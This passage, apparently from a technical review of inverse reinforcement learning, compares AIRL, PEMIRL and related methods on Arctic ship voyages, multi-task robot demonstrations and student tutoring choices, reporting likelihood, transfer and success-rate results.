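The models predicted the moves of 41 ships that were not in the training data. Averaged over ships, the log-likelihood of each actual move was −1.852 for the linear reward, −1.441 for AIRL and −1.621 for PEMIRL. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 15.7, 23.7 and 19.8 per cent. AIRL's nonlinear reward raised the likelihood by 50.9 per cent over the linear reward, and adding the context in PEMIRL lowered it by 16.5 per cent. Without AIRL in the comparison, PEMIRL's 26 per cent gain over the linear reward could easily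 have been attributed to the context.

The gain from the nonlinear reward is smaller, 30.3 per cent, when every decision counts equally instead of every ship. The linear model predicted the moves of a few ships very badly, and these ships weigh more in the average over ships. For the worst one, the typical probability of an actual move rose from 0.6 per cent with the linear reward to 22 per cent with AIRL. That ship alone accounts for about a fifth of the gap between the two models' averages. AIRL still did better on 36 of the 41 ships.

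### Why the context added nothing

PEMIRL's reward network did use its context. Changing only the context altered the reward 60 per cent as much as changing the state and action did. However, the context largely repeated information that the network already received. A linear formula could predict the ship's nine fixed properties from the context with an R² of 0.63 (1 would be perfect).

The researchers then removed those nine properties from every model's inputs, a test they had specified in advance. This should have made the context useful, but PEMIRL's likelihood was still about 17 per cent below AIRL's. AIRL did slightly better without the properties than with them.

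Removing the properties lowered the linear model's log-likelihood per decision from −1.757 to −1.896, about the level of random moves. This conflicts with a proof in the paper's appendix that a linear reward cannot use properties that stay constant during a voyage, because they add the same amount at every step. But voyages end at the goal, and a constant reward affects behaviour when episodes can differ in length.

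The voyage data also suggest that hidden preferences had little effect on the choice of route. The ratio of the variance between ships to the variance among each ship's own voyages was 2.47 for average speed, but only 0.14 for the straightness of the route and 0.38 for turning, so ships followed similar paths at different speeds. Across all measures of behaviour combined, the ratio was 2.45 when voyages were grouped by route and 0.83 when they were grouped by ship.

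On 82 routes with at least three voyages each, the researchers subtracted the route's average from every voyage. The ratio for ships' speeds fell from 3.66 to 0.44, which suggests that ships travel at different speeds mainly because they serve different routes. But the subtraction may remove too much, because there were only about four voyages per route, and if one ship made most of them, the route's average also reflects that ship's habits.

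From these analyses, the researchers derived a diagnostic for deciding whether a model needs a context variable:

1. Measure how much the demonstrators differ, and in which aspects of their behaviour.
2. Measure the differences again after accounting for observed conditions such as route and ice.
3. If little difference remains, start with a shared reward that is as flexible as the context model's. If much remains, train a context model and compare it with that shared reward.
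4. Check that the learned context affects the reward and contains more than the observed features.

The researchers devised the analysis of differences after the main experiments, and they have not yet shown a real dataset in which the diagnostic recommends a context and the context then helps. Results from a second region gave partial support. In the Gulf of St Lawrence, which they treat as ice-free, the nonlinear reward raised the likelihood per decision by only 8.5 per cent, and the context lowered it by 12.8 per cent. The smaller gain fits the idea that the nonlinear reward mainly captured the effects of ice. But the Gulf models also had no weather or ice inputs, and each was trained only once.

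The researchers simulated ships with two different directional habits and calculated that a model given each ship's true habit could raise the likelihood by 14 per cent. PEMIRL did not find the habits. A classifier used to identify them from PEMIRL's context was right half the time, no better than guessing, and PEMIRL again predicted moves less well than AIRL. PEMIRL can therefore miss an existing preference, so its failure on the real voyages does not establish that the captains had none.

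The results may also depend on the version of PEMIRL tested. Its information term had been unstable, so the researchers capped the rewards in that term and reduced its weight from the original 0.1 to 0.01. Restoring the original weight in the simulation improved PEMIRL, but not enough to match AIRL. In another simulation, where ships preferred more northerly or southerly routes, even knowing the true preference would have raised the likelihood by only 3 per cent, because the preference changed few decisions.

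### Measures that disagree

Likelihood measures how well a model predicts single moves from positions that real ships reached. The researchers also used each reward to generate complete routes and to train a new policy. The table gives the log-likelihood per decision and the share of test voyages in which the new policy reached the destination, with standard deviations over three runs where available.

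| Model | Log-likelihood | Destinations reached by new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | −1.76 | 17.5% |
| AIRL, raw classifier score | −1.49 | 59.1 ± 1.1% |
| PEMIRL, raw classifier score | −1.62 | 59.2 ± 5.2% |
| AIRL, original form | −1.43 | 80.9 ± 6.1% |
| PEMIRL, original code | −1.29 | 35 ± 24% |
| GAIL | −1.38 | 61.7 ± 10.6% |
| Behavioural cloning | −1.26 | no reward to test |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | −0.82 | no reward to test |
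| Random moves | −1.90 | 8.9% |

The linear reward predicted single moves worst but generated the most realistic routes. The largest gap between one of its routes and the real one averaged 45.6 kilometres, or six to seven cells. Routes from the AIRL and PEMIRL rewards were 12 to 14 times too long. In the six examples plotted, the linear reward's routes followed the right corridor but never reached the destination.

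A new policy trained on the linear reward performed badly. The share of voyages that reached the destination rose to 38.5 per cent, then fell to 17.5 per cent as the policy learned to loiter in cells with high rewards. The ships that the reward fitted were all travelling to a destination, and none had loitered in this way. If such a cell gives a reward of 0.5 per step and γ = 0.99, a ship that stays there for the full 512 steps collects a discounted total of nearly 50, while one that passes through similar cells and arrives after 80 steps collects about 28.

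Raw classifier scores, including GAIL's, fade as the learner approaches the expert. They could still train new policies here, probably because the learners never came close to the expert. The policy trained alongside PEMIRL's reward reached only 4.2 per cent of destinations, fewer than random moves did, so the classifier could probably still distinguish it from real ships. The new policies also trained on the same map with the same possible moves, so the rewards were tested on new ships and voyages but not under changed dynamics.

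The original form of AIRL, with a state-only reward and a separate shaping term, gave the best transfer. The map suits this form because moves are deterministic and adjacent hexagons usually share a neighbour, which links them as the theory of transfer requires. The original PEMIRL code had the best likelihood of any reward-learning method, but its rewards grew to magnitudes of about 1,000 and transferred unreliably. In one run, the new policy did no better than random moves. The imitation loss in the code's policy training probably explains much of its predictive accuracy, since behavioural cloning alone predicted slightly better.

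McKinney, Krueger and colleagues had also found, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), that rewards learned from human preferences can fail to train a new policy, and they called for more tests of this kind. The length of training also matters, as the loitering ships show. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that repaired rewards trained near-optimal new policies in simulations of traffic, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but it advises training a new policy for no longer than the policies used during the repair.

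Researchers can also compare rewards without training a policy. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes distance measures that ignore harmless differences, such as those due to reward shaping. These measures require the true reward, which is unknown for a real captain.

### The missing choice of speed

Ships differed most in their speed, but the models could choose only a direction. The researchers also merged repeated positions in the same cell, so a ship that waited a day for the ice to clear left the same record as one that sailed straight through. A context variable might still help predict speed or waiting. The findings are also limited to two types of ship and one way of representing their decisions.

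In *Inverse Control Constrained Optimization of Vessel Speed Decisions Under Environmental Risk*, Pant, Fernandez and Sahoo (2026) treated speed as the decision. They used about 14.3 million position records of 523 vessels in the US Arctic to estimate how each group of vessels weighs the risks from ice and to whales against keeping its usual speed. Ice strongly influenced fishing and passenger vessels, while tankers and pleasure craft were more sensitive to whales. Their method is not adversarial, and the groups are observed categories such as "tanker", so the results support giving a reward model the vessel's type but do not show that it needs a hidden context.

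### One discriminator for many tasks

Meta-learned IRL needs access to every training environment, which can be impractical. For example, demonstrations of robots cleaning many different homes may exist, but researchers cannot easily rebuild the homes. In *Generalize and Guide*, Ziyi Liu and Grace Zhang presented Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL (MPG), which learns from demonstrations of many tasks but acts only in the target task.

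MPG's discriminator d(τ,s,a) takes a demonstration τ and a single state-action pair, and outputs the probability that the pair is expert behaviour for the task in τ. Training raises

E_same[log d(τ,s,a)] + E_other[log(1 − d(τ,s,a))] + E_policy[log(1 − d(τ,s,a))].

The pairs come from experts on the same task in the first term, from experts on other tasks in the second and from the learner in the third. If τ shows a drawer being opened, steps from other drawer-opening demonstrations are positive examples, while an expert's steps in opening a window are negative ones. (The printed loss exchanges d and 1 − d. Minimising it as written would drive d to 0 or 1 without limit, so the form above is presumably what they intended.)

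A discriminator gives little guidance to a robot that has strayed far from anything an expert did. MPG therefore also learns a function p(s) that estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. Training makes p as large as possible on the learner's states, subject to

p(s_t) ≤ p(s_{t+1}) + ζ, and p = 0 on expert states.

Here ζ is the amount each step adds to the limit on p, which Liu and Zhang set to 0.001. If the learner has found a path of three steps from some state to an expert state, the constraints limit p there to 0.003. A second path of five steps would allow 0.005, but the shorter path sets the limit. Maximising p pushes it up to that limit, so p measures the shortest known path back to an expert state. In practice, penalties enforce the constraints approximately. The learner's own states also count as expert states when the discriminator's confidence in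 them meets a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9.

The policy's reward combines the two functions:

R = d(s_t,a_t) + λ[p(s_t) − p(s_{t+1})].

With λ = 100, the second part of the reward adds 0.1 for a step towards the expert's states and subtracts 0.1 for a step away, while the discriminator's part lies between 0 and 1. The second part is potential-based shaping without the discount factor, so the robot gains nothing from it by moving back and forth.

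### Results on robot tasks

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, stacking coloured blocks and seven robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pulling a lever. The learner received between 2 and 25 demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each related task. Starting positions varied, and in the arm tasks the positions of the table and the objects on it also varied. The results table gives average success rates over the nine tasks, with five runs each.

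| Method | Use of the other tasks' demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| MPG | Train a shared discriminator | 81.2% |
| Cloning, conditioned on a demonstration | Train the policy | 40.7% |
| GAIL | Serve as negative examples | 35.9% |
| Multi-task AIRL | Train a shared discriminator | 26.1% |
| PEMIRL | Meta-train in all the environments | 11.0% |

MPG had the highest average on eight of the nine tasks. Its lead over the best alternative, chosen separately for each task, averaged 24.7 percentage points. The lead was not clear on locking a door, where MPG succeeded 57.6 per cent of the time and the best alternative 52.0 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of ±31.8 and ±16.7 points.

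PEMIRL scored low mainly because the test did not suit the method. It had to divide a fixed amount of training among all the tasks, although only the target task counted. The other methods started from a cloned policy, which PEMIRL could not do because its policy needs a context. The arm tasks also have different dynamics, whereas PEMIRL assumes that the dynamics are the same across tasks. The experiment is good evidence that meta-training is an inefficient way to learn a single task, but it does not measure how well PEMIRL adapts to many new tasks after training.

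Multi-task AIRL used the same discriminator architecture and training procedure as MPG, so a shared discriminator was not enough by itself. The ablations support this conclusion. Rewarding the policy with only the discriminator or only the distance function gave worse results than combining them. In most environments, MPG without the other tasks' demonstrations did about as well as with the distance function alone, so the discriminator helped mainly because of those demonstrations. In block stacking, performance improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four, but not from four to eight. In lever pulling, adding tasks made hardly any difference.

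The advantage also shrinks when the target task has plenty of data. With 200 target demonstrations, MPG succeeded 85 per cent of the time on five tasks, while cloning, GAIL and another imitation method averaged 70 per cent.

MPG's reward cannot train a new policy from scratch, unlike the best Arctic rewards. Liu and Zhang list this as a limitation and attribute it to training the reward alongside the policy. They also tested an earlier multi-task discriminator, trained only on demonstrations and then frozen. Policies learned to exploit it, and it averaged 14.6 per cent. MPG's 81.2 per cent therefore measures how well a robot learns a task from few demonstrations, and is little evidence of whether the reward describes the expert's objective.

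### What the demonstration adds to the state

Pooling data helped in both studies. The Arctic AIRL model learned one reward from 1,000 voyages by many ships, and it predicted the voyages of unfamiliar ships better than the model with a context for each ship. An Arctic voyage depends heavily on the destination, the ice and the ship, and the models already received all of these as inputs, so the context could add little. In MPG's tasks, by contrast, the demonstration supplies information that the state lacks. The maze state gives the positions of four balls but not which one is the goal, and the block-stacking state does not specify which colours to stack.

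Vaidheeswaran and colleagues hid the ship's properties and inferred the context from the ship's other voyages, which could reveal a captain's lasting preferences but not the current voyage's destination. If they had hidden the destination instead, a context inferred from part of the current voyage would probably have helped.

Liu and Zhang did not test a version of MPG that kept the other tasks' data but removed the demonstration from the discriminator's input, which would have been the counterpart of the Arctic comparison between AIRL and PEMIRL. The nearest test treated the other tasks as positive or negative examples for GAIL, and neither variant was competitive.

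### Students with different strategies

Modelling differences between students appeared to help in one study. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) compared AIRL with other methods on choices that 53 students made while using a computer tutor for probability. Before each problem, a student chose to solve it alone, solve it with the tutor or read a worked example. The 53 were the students, out of 128, who had improved most or stayed in the top group. Islam and colleagues first reported the comparison in *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* (2024).

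AIRL predicted 36.5 per cent of the choices correctly, little better than guessing among three options. Energy-based distribution matching (EDM), which fits one policy to the recorded choices and states without acting in an environment, reached 73.7 per cent. EM-EDM, a version that sorts students into groups with different rewards, reached 79.5 per cent. When the methods learned from one year's students and predicted the next year's choices, AIRL reached 34.1 per cent, EDM 66.9 per cent and EM-EDM 74.5 per cent.

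AIRL's result is weak evidence against the method. AIRL needs an environment the learner can act in, and Islam notes that students are hard to simulate. Behavioural cloning, which needs no simulator, also scored only 35.4 per cent, even though EDM is trained partly for the same goal of making the recorded choices likely. The large gap between behavioural cloning and EDM suggests that the simpler methods were poorly fitted to these data.

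The gain from grouping students also needs a stricter test, because four policies are more flexible than one and the study did not compare them with a single-policy model of equal flexibility. That control changed the conclusion in the Arctic study. EM-EDM also assigns students to groups based on their own choices. If it used the test choices to assign groups and then predicted those same choices, its measured accuracy would be too high. The Arctic study avoided this problem by inferring each ship's context from three voyages excluded from scoring.
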